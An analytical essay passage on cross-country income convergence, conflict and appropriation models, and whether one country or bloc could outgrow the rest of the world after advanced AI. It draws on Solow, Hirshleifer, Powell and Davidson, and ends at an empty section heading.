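Most people can't move freely between countries, so countries resemble the separate actors in the two-actor model more than cities do. If a country's growth rate rose with its size or wealth, the largest or richest economies would pull away from the rest. Economists have mostly tested this with income per person, because they wanted to know whether living standards in poor countries would catch up.

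Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicts that rich and poor economies will converge. Machines are scarce in a poor country, so an extra one adds more output there than in a rich country. Suppose two countries have the same technology, capital earns a third of income, and the poor country has a tenth as much capital per worker. The poor country produces 46% as much per worker as the rich one, but an extra machine there adds 4.6 times as much output. If both countries save the same fraction of income, the poor one grows faster until it catches up.

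### Three kinds of convergence

Unconditional convergence means that poor countries grow faster on average, whatever their policies. Economists test for it with the regression

growth rate = α − λ × ln(initial income per person) + chance

If λ is positive, poor countries are catching up. If growth rose with a country's own wealth, λ would be negative.

Conditional convergence means that a country grows faster the further it is below its own long-run level of income, which depends on saving, schooling, government and so on. Economists test for it by adding those influences, X, to the regression:

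growth rate = α − λ × ln(initial income per person) + θX + chance

Conditional convergence can hold while rich countries grow faster than poor ones. Suppose growth is 2% a year plus 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio of long-run to current income. A country with an income of 10 and a long-run level of 11 grows at 2.2%. Another with an income of 40 and a long-run level of 80 grows at 3.4%, because it is proportionally further below its long-run level.

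A convergence club is a group of countries whose incomes converge with each other but not with those of other groups. In 1995, Steven Durlauf and Paul Johnson tested for such clubs by grouping countries according to initial income and literacy, then estimating α and λ separately for each group. They used starting conditions because countries chosen for having similar final incomes will appear to have converged.

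### Early tests

The first well-known test had this problem. In *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986), William Baumol compared 16 countries between 1870 and 1979 and found that the poorer ones had almost completely caught up. Bradford De Long replied in 1988 that long-run data existed mainly for countries that had since become rich. The sample included Japan but not Argentina, which had been richer in 1870. When De Long repeated the test on countries that had looked promising in 1870, the estimated convergence fell by more than 40%. Moderate errors in the 1870 figures could explain the rest, since underestimating a country's initial income exaggerates its later growth.

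Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 1992 that American states converged unconditionally at about 2% a year, which halves a gap in 35 years. Countries converged at a similar rate only after Barro and Sala-i-Martin controlled for school enrolment and government consumption.

Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil reached a similar conclusion in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992). Among 98 countries, income in 1960 barely predicted growth over the next 25 years. After they allowed for saving, population growth and schooling, countries converged at about 1.4% a year. These three variables accounted for nearly 80% of the differences in income between countries, which suggested that differences in technology mattered little. Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare objected in 1997 that this measure of schooling exaggerated differences in skills, and attributed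 at least half of the income gaps to productivity.

Danny Quah objected to the regressions themselves because they describe an average country, which can hide a split between rich and poor groups. In 1993 he sorted 118 countries into five groups by income relative to the world average and measured how often they changed groups. Countries with less than a quarter of the average had a 97% chance of still being in that group a year later, and those with more than twice the average had a 99% chance. If the yearly odds of changing groups stayed the same, 24% of countries would eventually be in the poorest group and 27% in the richest, with fewer in each of the three groups between. Quah called this pattern "twin peaks". Countries could still move between the peaks. With a 3% chance of leaving each year, a country would stay in the poorest group for about 33 years on average.

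Peter Phillips and Donggyu Sul (2007) developed a way to find clubs without choosing the groups in advance. They divide the logarithm of each country's income by the average logarithm for all countries, and call the variance of these ratios in year t H(t). They then estimate

ln(H(1)/H(t)) − 2 × ln(ln t) = a + b × ln t + chance

If incomes converge, H(t) shrinks towards zero and the left side of the equation rises. The test rejects convergence if b is clearly negative. If the whole sample fails the test, the method starts with the richest countries, adds others as long as the group still passes, and then repeats the process with the remaining countries. Phillips and Sul applied the method to 152 countries between 1970 and 2003. They rejected convergence for the world as a whole and found several convergence clubs, the largest with 50 members.

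### Catch-up since the 1990s

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that poor countries began catching up with rich ones in the mid-1990s. (This is Dev Patel, not Trammell's co-author Dwarkesh Patel.) American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990, and nine times in 2017.

The average catch-up was much slower than India's. Across 124 countries between 2000 and 2019, a country with a tenth of another's income typically grew about 0.9 percentage points a year faster. At that pace, it takes around 170 years to close half of an income gap. Patel and colleagues attribute the change mainly to faster growth in poor countries. In the 1980s, 42% of low-income countries had negative average growth, compared with 16% in the 2000s and 2010s. Middle-income countries grew fastest, which is evidence against the idea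 that countries get stuck at middle income.

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found the same turn and offered an explanation. Poor countries' policies, institutions and education had become more like those of rich countries. Differences in institutions had also come to matter less for growth. To see why this affects the result, let the slope be the change in growth as income rises, so a negative slope means catch-up:

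unconditional slope = conditional slope + (effect of institutions on growth × improvement in institutions with income)

If the conditional slope is −1 and the product in brackets is 1, the unconditional slope is 0, so income doesn't predict growth. If the product falls to 0.4 while the conditional slope stays at −1, the unconditional slope is −0.6 and poor countries catch up.

Manufacturing converges much faster. Rodrik (2011), in *Unconditional Convergence*, found that labour productivity in individual manufacturing industries had been catching up at 3.0% to 5.6% a year since 1990, whatever the country's policies. This suggests that production methods spread between countries fairly well. Whole economies lag because few workers in the poorest countries have factory jobs.

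Faster growth in poor countries doesn't necessarily make incomes more equal across countries, because new shocks keep pushing incomes apart. Mendez (2026, *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*) estimates a catch-up rate of 0.36% a year since 2000, close to Patel and colleagues' figure, but finds that incomes have become 91% more dispersed since 1960.

Poor countries may have already stopped catching up with rich ones. Patel and his co-authors published the essay *We Were Wrong About Convergence* in January 2026. According to Hoffman's *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?*, they now think the trend has reversed and poor countries are falling behind again. Hoffman also describes David Oks's explanation that China's building boom raised incomes in countries exporting copper, iron, soybeans and oil until Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. *Today in the Markets* reports that income per person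 was essentially uncorrelated with growth between 2015 and 2022.

The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* estimates that about half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with the richest since 2019. Its *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects that developing economies outside China and India will lose nearly a decade of convergence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu expects catching up to remain harder because governments increasingly restrict trade and technology for security reasons.

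A stall in convergence is bad for poor countries, but it is weak evidence for a takeover. It means that λ has returned to about zero, so growth no longer depends on income. A takeover would require rich countries to grow faster than poor ones by a margin that keeps widening.

### Income per person and total size

These regressions also measure output per person, but a takeover depends on an economy's total output. India's economy is roughly 40 times the size of Luxembourg's, although Luxembourg is far richer per person. Most of the regressions give every country equal weight, so China has no more influence on the result than a country of a few million people.

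A poor country can fall behind in income per person while catching up in total output. Mali's income per person has fallen further behind that of rich countries since 1800, but its total output has recently grown faster than America's because its population is growing by about 3% a year. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of Mali's, so it would grow about 32 times as fast if the own-size exponent p were 0.5, and twice as fast if p were 0.1. Mali is only one country, and population growth has little to do with technology, but any effect of size this large should be easy to see.

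The growth of the largest economy over time is also informative. World Bank figures for 111 countries compare growth in income per person:

| Period | United States | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1979 | 2.7% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 1980–1999 | 2.4% a year | 1.4% a year |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2% a year | 2.4% a year |

The American economy grew nearly sixfold over these six decades, while its growth per person slowed. It grew faster than the average country only in the middle period.

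Figures from interest.co.nz show that America's share of world output peaked at 31.4% in 2001 and is about 26% today. The G7, a group of rich democracies, led the BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) by 57 percentage points of world output in 2000 and by 25 in 2016. The gap has hardly changed since. The United States has pulled away from other rich countries such as Britain, so its size may still help it. But something other than size allowed China to grow faster from a smaller start.

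### Why large countries aren't richer

Some growth models predicted that larger countries would grow faster. In Romer's 1990 model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. Charles Jones pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth had shown no lasting rise.

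Jones's alternative was that ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier growth models. In a simple version,

growth rate of A = h × L × A^(−β)

where A is technology, L is the number of researchers, h is their productivity and β again measures how much harder research becomes. If L grows at a steady rate, the level of technology is eventually proportional to L^(1/β). Suppose two isolated countries have equally productive researchers, whose numbers grow at the same rate, but one has twice as many. With β = 1, that country ends up with twice the technology, and the ratio then stays at two. Ideas can therefore give a larger country a lasting lead without giving it permanently faster growth.

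Even that lead is hard to find in the data. In *Size Really Doesn't Matter* (2006), Andrew Rose compared about 200 countries over 40 years and found that larger ones were less open to trade but did not otherwise differ systematically from smaller ones, including in income. This fits Kremer's view that countries share a common pool of ideas.

Another possible explanation is that large countries are poorly connected internally. Natalia Ramondo, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Milagro Saborío-Rodríguez (2016) calculated that a standard trade model with strong scale effects puts Denmark's income per person at 40% of America's, when the actual figure was 94%. Allowing for the cost of trade between regions of the same country raised the prediction to 81%. Because the United States is more like a collection of smaller markets than one huge market, the advantage of size may be real but much weaker than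 the standard model implies.

### How thresholds create clubs

Countries can also split into rich and poor clubs without either group's growth accelerating indefinitely. In *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development* (1990), Costas Azariadis and Allan Drazen suggested that the benefits of education jump once enough of the population is skilled. A country below that level stays poor because training pays too little for many people to bother, while a country above it moves towards a higher level of income.

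Suppose each country's capital in the next generation is the square root of its current capital. Once capital exceeds 3, better technology makes the result three times as large. Two countries start just either side of the threshold:

| Generation | Country A's capital | Country B's capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
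| Eventually | 9 | 1 | 9 |

In the first generation, a tiny lead becomes a threefold one, which looks like the start of a takeover. The ratio then levels off at 9 because each country has diminishing returns on its own side of the threshold. If technology later improves at the same rate in both countries, both grow and the ratio stays at 9. Country B could also join the rich club with one large investment that takes it past the threshold, whereas under the own-size law it would have to overtake the leader.

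Rapid early divergence between countries is therefore not enough to show that p is positive. Azariadis and Drazen found that countries rarely grew fast unless their workers were unusually well educated for the country's income. This is consistent with a threshold in education but doesn't prove that one exists.

### Catch-up after full automation

Trammell and Patel argue that catch-up depends on poor countries having plenty of underused labour, which imported machines and methods can quickly make more productive. They cite a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the point that this source of growth disappears once capital can easily replace workers. Trammell and Patel say catch-up has happened over roughly the past 75 years, which is longer than the regressions support, but their mechanism doesn't depend on the dates.

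In the earlier example of Solow's model, the poor country had a tenth of the rich country's capital per person but 46% of its income per person, because its workers could make up for some of the missing machines. Under full automation, income would be proportional to capital, so the poor country would have 10% of the rich country's income per person, and an extra machine would add the same output in both countries. If the two countries saved the same fraction of income and their populations grew at the same rate, the ratio of their incomes per person would stay at 10:1.

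If catch-up ended, then, the gap would widen and then stay constant, without any takeover. The rich country would keep gaining share only if it saved more, earned higher returns as it grew, or took the poor country's resources. Natural resources might help some poor countries, but they account for a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have. Trammell and Patel give the example of South Africa, where foreigners own about half.

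Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, describes how poor countries could do even worse than this. Robots could take over the export industries that relied on cheap labour. Those exports pay for foreign equipment, bring local firms into contact with demanding customers, and give them a larger market than the one at home. High returns in rich countries would also draw investment away from poor ones and make borrowing more expensive. Early AI would mostly speed up office work, a small part of an economy like that of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The result is a poverty trap of the kind that threshold models describe, in which too little investment keeps production low, which leaves too little to invest the next year.

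Proenca thinks countries might escape by helping local firms buy AI-driven machines. Governments would find out what stops firms from investing, such as a lack of credit or electricity, and fix it. Higher output would then pay for more machines. Proenca deliberately chose a hard case and is unsure about the solution.

Optimists think the technology would still spread. Robot designs are nonrival, so a robot bought in Kinshasa could be as productive as one in Chicago. Trammell and Patel themselves expect that once skilled labour is no longer the bottleneck, robot factories could go almost anywhere, even to places with few people or little education. Output could then rise quickly in poor countries, although the profits would go abroad if foreigners owned the factories. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, expects AI, new energy technology and regional trade to make rapid progress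 possible in the 2030s if countries prepare. But the World Bank warns that countries without the right conditions for adopting AI could fall further behind.

Evidence from past technologies gives some support to both sides. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why New Technologies Do Not Make Poor Countries Rich*, Diego Comin explains that poor countries have become much quicker to adopt new technologies over the past two centuries but still use them less intensively. If people in Mali use chatbots on their phones but the country's farms and factories still have no robots, adoption is at a very early stage.

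A delay matters more if growth speeds up, just as it does among AI developers that copy one another. Proenca quotes Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who consider double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and 4% to 5% more reasonable. Suppose growth starts at 2% everywhere and poor countries follow the leaders' growth path ten years late. If the leaders speed up to 4.5%, the income gap widens by 28% and then stops widening. It grows 2.2-fold if they reach 10%, and 16-fold if they reach 30%.

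## How conflict and appropriation change shares

Most of the models so far assume that actors keep what they produce. But a country that is falling behind can use its resources to take what a richer one produces, and a leader can do the same to its rivals. Whether this narrows or widens the gap depends mainly on how much a small advantage in force changes what each side ends up with.

### Contest success functions

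Economists describe a fight with a contest success function, which turns each side's effort into its share of a prize. The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides put in efforts F₁ and F₂, the first side's share is

F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

A side's share of the prize can also be read as its probability of winning the whole prize. The exponent m on each side's effort measures how decisive the conflict is. With efforts of 60 and 40, the stronger side gets 60% of the prize if m is 1, 77% if m is 3, and 98% if m is 10.

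Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived this formula from a few axioms, the main one being that the result between two sides doesn't depend on anyone else's weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from data, so the values of m below are only illustrations.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer sides often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight. In the simplest version of his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Their combined output goes into a common pool, which the contest function divides between them.

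If the leader has 60 units of resources, the follower has 40, and m is 1, each side does best by putting 25 units into fighting. The leader then produces 35 and the follower 15, and each gets half of the pool of 50. Fighting uses up half of all resources and turns their 60:40 split into equal incomes.

An extra unit of fighting raises a side's share of the pool but makes the pool one unit smaller. Each side stops where the gain equals the loss, which gives

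F₁ = m × (follower's share) × pool

F₂ = m × (leader's share) × pool

The leader and the follower must put equal effort into fighting. If the leader fought harder, it would have the larger share, but under the equations its effort would then be the smaller one. Each side's effort is m/(2(1 + m)) of the total resources, which is 25% when m is 1 and 37.5% when m is 3.

The follower puts so much into fighting because most of the pool is the leader's output. If it put in only 5 units against the leader's 25, it would get a sixth of a pool of 70, or 11.7. Moving one more unit from production to fighting would raise that to 13.4. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, quotes Hirshleifer's examples, including the Vietnam War and the poor nomads who raided rich cities.

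A follower with less than the required 25% or 37.5% can't match the leader's effort. It does best by producing nothing and putting everything into fighting. Solving for the leader's best reply gives these ratios between the two incomes:

| Split of resources | Income ratio, m = 1 | Income ratio, m = 3 | Income ratio, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 75:25 | 1:1 | 2.6:1 | 3.7:1 |
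| 90:10 | 2.2:1 | 9:1 | 14:1 |
| 99:1 | 9:1 | 69:1 | 116:1 |

With m at 1, even a follower with 1% of the resources gets 10% of the income. If each side's income became its resources for the next round, a 99:1 split would become equal after three rounds. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough, which in this version of the model means an m above 3.

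The paradox depends on strong assumptions, especially that all output can be seized by either side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it may not hold when the two sides' outputs don't add together. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, built a model where it holds for conflict within a group but not between groups. The paradox may therefore describe politics within a country better than war between countries.

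The effect of a technological lead also depends on whether the lead is in making goods or weapons. By Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, a side that is twice as productive at making goods, but no better at making weapons, gets only 41% of the pool when m is 1, because it gives up more output for each weapon and so fights less. Better weapons have the opposite effect. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a fight over a prize of fixed value. A side whose weapons are twice as effective ends up with four times its rival's winnings, net of effort, and a tenfold advantage gives a hundredfold difference, provided each side has the resources for the effort it would like to make. If the prize is so valuable that both sides spend everything they have, and their weapons are equally good, their winnings are proportional to their resources, which might be the case in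 a race for unclaimed resources.

### When the larger force wins everything

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the other side. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces and k is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units,

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

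Under these equations A² − B² stays constant, which gives Lanchester's square law its name. If 60 units fight 40 of equal quality to the end, the larger force finishes with √(3,600 − 1,600), or about 45 units. If each unit destroys one enemy unit every ten days, the ratio of the larger force to the smaller rises from 1.5 to 2.6 after four days and 9.6 after seven, and the smaller force is gone after eight.

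This is a finite-time takeover in the strict sense, and no quantity has to become infinite. In the earlier example with an own-size exponent p of 0.5, the leader had to grow about 1,600-fold to get from 60:40 to 99:1. Here the leader reaches 100% while losing a quarter of its force.

In hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can face only one opponent at a time, both sides lose the same number and the larger force has only 20 left. Long-range weapons make numbers count for more because the entire larger force can fire at once. Under the square law, a force outnumbered 1.5 to 1 needs to be 2.25 times as effective per unit to break even, and one outnumbered 10 to 1 needs to be 100 times as effective. Large gaps in quality do occur, as in the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, when a few dozen Americans with fast-loading rifles held off a far larger Lakota force (Johnson and MacKay, 2015).

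Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that Lanchester's battle is the contest function with m at infinity, since the stronger side is certain to win. He thinks real wars are often less decisive, because the losers can hide, information is poor and the winners get tired. For these cases he uses a function that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In one of his examples, a side that values the prize a quarter as much as its rival doesn't fight and still keeps 7% of the prize. Distance also protects weaker countries, although aircraft and missiles have reduced that protection.

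Conflict is therefore most likely to equalize shares when the poorer side can seize the richer side's output and still has at least a quarter of the total resources. It amplifies the leader's advantage when forces meet in the open, or when the leader's technology improves its weapons as much as its factories. As a leader grows under the own-size law, conflict shifts from equalizing shares towards amplifying its advantage, so a follower that intends to fight does better to fight early. In the 70-year example, the follower can match the leader's fighting effort until year 50 if m is 1, but only until year 16 if m is 3.

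### Why a fast rise invites attack

War is costly, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing in advance to the split that fighting would produce on average. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons they might not. Each side may misjudge the other's strength or resolve, and neither can be sure the other will keep its promises.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when a state's inability to commit to a promise is enough to cause a war. Suppose a rising state has a 60% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance next year, and that war destroys 20 of the 100 units at stake. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 40% of the remaining 80, or 32. If it waits, the rising state can demand at least the 72 it could expect from fighting (90% of 80), which leaves at most 28. The rising state would promise to leave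 32, since it also wants to avoid a war today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise a year later.

In general, if Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys, a patient declining state prefers to attack when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 10%, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20%, the increase has to be more than 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough, which may be why nuclear weapons discourage this kind of war.

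The increase has to happen within one round of bargaining, because the rising state can compensate its rival for a slower shift in power a little each year. If the shift is sudden, the rising state can hand over at most the current year's output in advance, which may be too little.

Fast divergence can therefore lead the side falling behind to start a war that interrupts it. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war equals its wealth share, and the two sides renegotiate once a year. In the 70-year example, the leader's share never rises by more than two points in a year, so attacking makes sense only if war destroys less than about 2%. If everything ran a hundred times faster, the leader would go from 60% to 99% in just over eight months, and attacking would make sense if war destroyed less than 28%.

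Equal rivals may also want to fight, because the winner will not need to arm later. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model with m = 1, equal sides that care as much about the future as about the present prefer war if it destroys less than 20%. Patience helps an owner accumulate wealth peacefully, but in this model it also makes war more attractive.

Some experimental evidence suggests that unequal power makes agreement harder. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had people bargain under the threat of a fight. Participants who chose their own demands fought more often when their strengths were more unequal, but the imbalance made no difference to how often they fought when a mediator proposed the split.

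### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay estimates a better than even chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others, perhaps by outgrowing them. Other countries could not then hold it to its agreements. They would also struggle to judge its progress, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms it runs. The essay suggests building AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others, which would make a promise of restraint easier to believe.

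Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to rely on threats instead. States can already use cyberattacks and other sabotage against an AI project they consider destabilizing. If every state expects its own bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none has much reason to make one. Hendrycks et al. call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks.

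Powell's condition helps explain why sabotage is tempting. If an attack on a data centre destroyed only 1% of what the two countries were competing over, preventing a shift in power of little more than one percentage point would justify it. Under the own-size law, when both sides have the same growth constant, whichever is larger after the attack goes on to win. Destroying half of the leader's capital therefore reverses the outcome if the leader was less than twice as large as the follower. If the leader was three times as large, the attack only delays its victory.

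*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects that deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and that it could lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. The paper still considers deterrence promising, partly because each side would slow the other down instead of racing.

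That instability seems the most serious problem for MAIM. A leader that expects sabotage has a strong reason to protect its data centres, and each improvement makes the easier forms of attack less useful. But a delay could still be valuable if it gave the two sides time to reach an enforceable agreement.

### Taxes and expropriation

Within a country, the poorer side usually takes from the richer one by voting. In *Theorizing about conflict*, Hirshleifer counts redistributive politics as a form of conflict, along with crime, lawsuits and strikes. He also used the paradox of power to explain why governments move income from rich to poor. Votes give the poor an advantage that soldiers don't, because a household whose wealth share falls from 40% to 1% keeps the same number of votes.

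The later a tax starts, the higher it must be to stop a takeover. In the 70-year example, a yearly tax of about 0.5% of the leader's wealth would initially hold the split at 60:40, if the follower paid nothing and neither side received the revenue. The rate would have to rise as both fortunes grew. If the government waited until year 65, it would need to take about 18% a year to stop the ratio from rising further, and at 99:1 it would need to take 63%.

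Governments have greatly reduced top wealth shares in the past. Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* estimates that the richest tenth of Europeans owned about 90% of private wealth in 1910 and about 60% in 1970. The share ratio R therefore fell from 9 to 1.5, as if the wealth of the richest tenth had grown three percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's for 60 years. Piketty attributes much of the fall to the two world wars and the policies that came with them, including inflation, nationalization and high taxes. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 7% in 1913 to 94% in 1944.

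In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality substantially. In Japan, the income share of the top 1% fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Revolutions can be just as fast. The Bolsheviks nationalized Russia's banks and large industries within a year of taking power. Expropriation is therefore one of the few responses that could be fast enough to counter a takeover lasting months, as long as the state still controls the territory where the leader keeps its assets.

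Sweden's experience suggests that war was not necessary to reduce top wealth shares. The country stayed out of both world wars, yet the wealth share of its top 1% fell from more than half in the early twentieth century to about a fifth by 1980. The economist Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that top shares fell across the West mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, and less because large fortunes were destroyed. This process would help little after full automation, because people without capital would have no wages to save.

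Scheidel accepts that most wars before the twentieth century did not level wealth, since victorious elites often kept the spoils. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the rich heavily after 1914 because conscripting millions of ordinary people made it seem fair to demand a sacrifice from the wealthy too. A government that fought with machines would need few conscripts, so a future war could destroy a lot of wealth without creating the same pressure to tax the rich.

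## Whether one country, bloc or company could outgrow the rest of the world

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output through growth alone, without seizing anything from other countries. He sees this as a route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. *Against racing to AGI* explains that people who want their government to race for advanced AI usually see such an advantage as what winning would bring, because they expect economic superiority to turn into military superiority.

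A much larger economy doesn't automatically give a country power over its rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States. Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked this, though he thinks a country that far ahead would eventually find a way to disable its rivals' weapons.

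### The basic argument

Davidson starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do essentially all mental and physical work. An economy today can't simply buy more workers with its output. After AGI it could, and the extra labour would produce more output, which would buy more labour.

By itself, this feedback produces only the steady growth of the AK model, in which shares stay constant. For growth to accelerate, a larger economy must also improve its technology faster. Davidson expects the two kinds of feedback to work together, but he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

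His charts assume that each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for every country. This is the own-size law with p = 1 and an initial growth rate of kY₀. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and starts out growing at 3% a year, Britain grows at less than 0.4%. The American formula reaches infinity after 33 years and the British one after 267. Davidson uses this equation as an illustration, and the evidence from countries gives no support for an exponent that high.

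The argument would also work with a lower exponent, and without infinite growth. Davidson considers two countries on the same accelerating path, with the leader 50% larger. At today's growth rate of 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader becomes 128 times as large as the follower. This result requires growth to speed up a lot and the follower to stay about 14 years behind. Most of the objections are about whether the follower would stay that far behind.

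### Why the leader needs a majority

Countries that trade with each other grow together as a bloc, so the United States, with a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc of all the other countries. With p = 1, the American share would fall to 1% by the time that bloc had grown 49-fold. This also puts the United States in a weak position in trade negotiations. Davidson doubts that it could negotiate a majority share, since the obvious fair deal keeps everyone's share constant and a century of trade hasn't given it a majority.

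He thinks AI could give one country a majority of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. America's output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that 1:3 ratio by eight gives 8:3, or 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. Britain is a weaker precedent than this calculation implies, because its rise took four centuries and never brought it close to a majority. A small country can also grow by selling to a much larger world market, which is harder for a country that already has a quarter of world output.

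An alliance could get there sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. But a bare majority has to grow much more than a comfortable one to reach 99:1:

| Leader | Starting share | Growth factor (G), p = 1 | Growth factor (G), p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies today | 50.5% | 4,850 | 790,000 |
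| The earlier 60:40 example | 60% | 196 | 1,600 |
| China, after an eightfold gain | 67% | 98 | 470 |
| United States, after an eightfold gain | 73% | 59 | 200 |

If Australia alone left the alliance, the remaining members would have 49%, and the rest of the world could outgrow them instead.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might then split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could form a new bloc and outgrow the other 25, and so on until only two people were left. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

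Davidson suggests they might start anyway. Some would accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, and AI might let them enforce a promise not to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing: a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. The growth required is another obstacle to repeated splits. With p = 1, each of the first two rounds would take about 2,400-fold growth, or nearly six-million-fold in total, so the winners might reach physical limits before they could turn on one another.

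### The cost of leaving the trading system

The most advanced chips depend on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover ASML's methods. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would still leave the leader with more than half of world output. If output were already doubling every year or even every week, a country might accept a short setback to gain permanent dominance. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got a deal that preserved its lead.

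This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. If the output of a leader with 60% fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to a half, the two sides would be equal. A leader with 73% would still be slightly ahead if its output shrank by a factor 2.6 times as large as everyone else's. The setback might also last a long time. With p = 1, an economy cut to a third of its size also grows a third as fast. For a leader growing at 30% a year, this would move the date of infinite output from about three years away to ten, unless it rebuilt the missing industries first.

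### Why diffusion is the hardest objection

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because copying could be extremely hard to stop. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart showing that performance rose with the amount of computing used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build.

When ideas leak between the two sides, even a leader with a large majority can need far more growth to pull away. If p is 1 and no ideas leak, a leader that starts with 73% must grow 59-fold to reach 99:1. It must grow about 5,500-fold if each side can use half of the other's ideas, and about 48-million-fold if each can use three quarters.

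A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to control its own companies. Suppose an American firm sells AI services to a German manufacturer. Both firms profit, so both want the deal. But the manufacturer also learns how to make better products, which lowers America's future share of world output, and neither firm bears that loss. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many such sales, making its own citizens poorer in the short run, while Chinese companies offered the same customers an alternative.

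The pressure to sell abroad would be strong because AI labour is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German owners could keep most of the gain, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices. In either case, the German government can tax the production because it takes place in Germany.

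Davidson describes two situations in which a leading country or bloc might try to outgrow the rest of the world. A small group could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI systems to run its government and economy, and block any trade that helped rivals. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries for reasons of security or ideology, building on their existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same.

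Current American policy could both help and hinder the country in outgrowing the rest of the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull away from the rest, and describes a strategy of establishing global dominance through technology exports. These exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but Davidson's argument requires nearly the opposite of selling technology abroad. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep a leader below 90% of world output.

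### Whether a six-month lead would be enough

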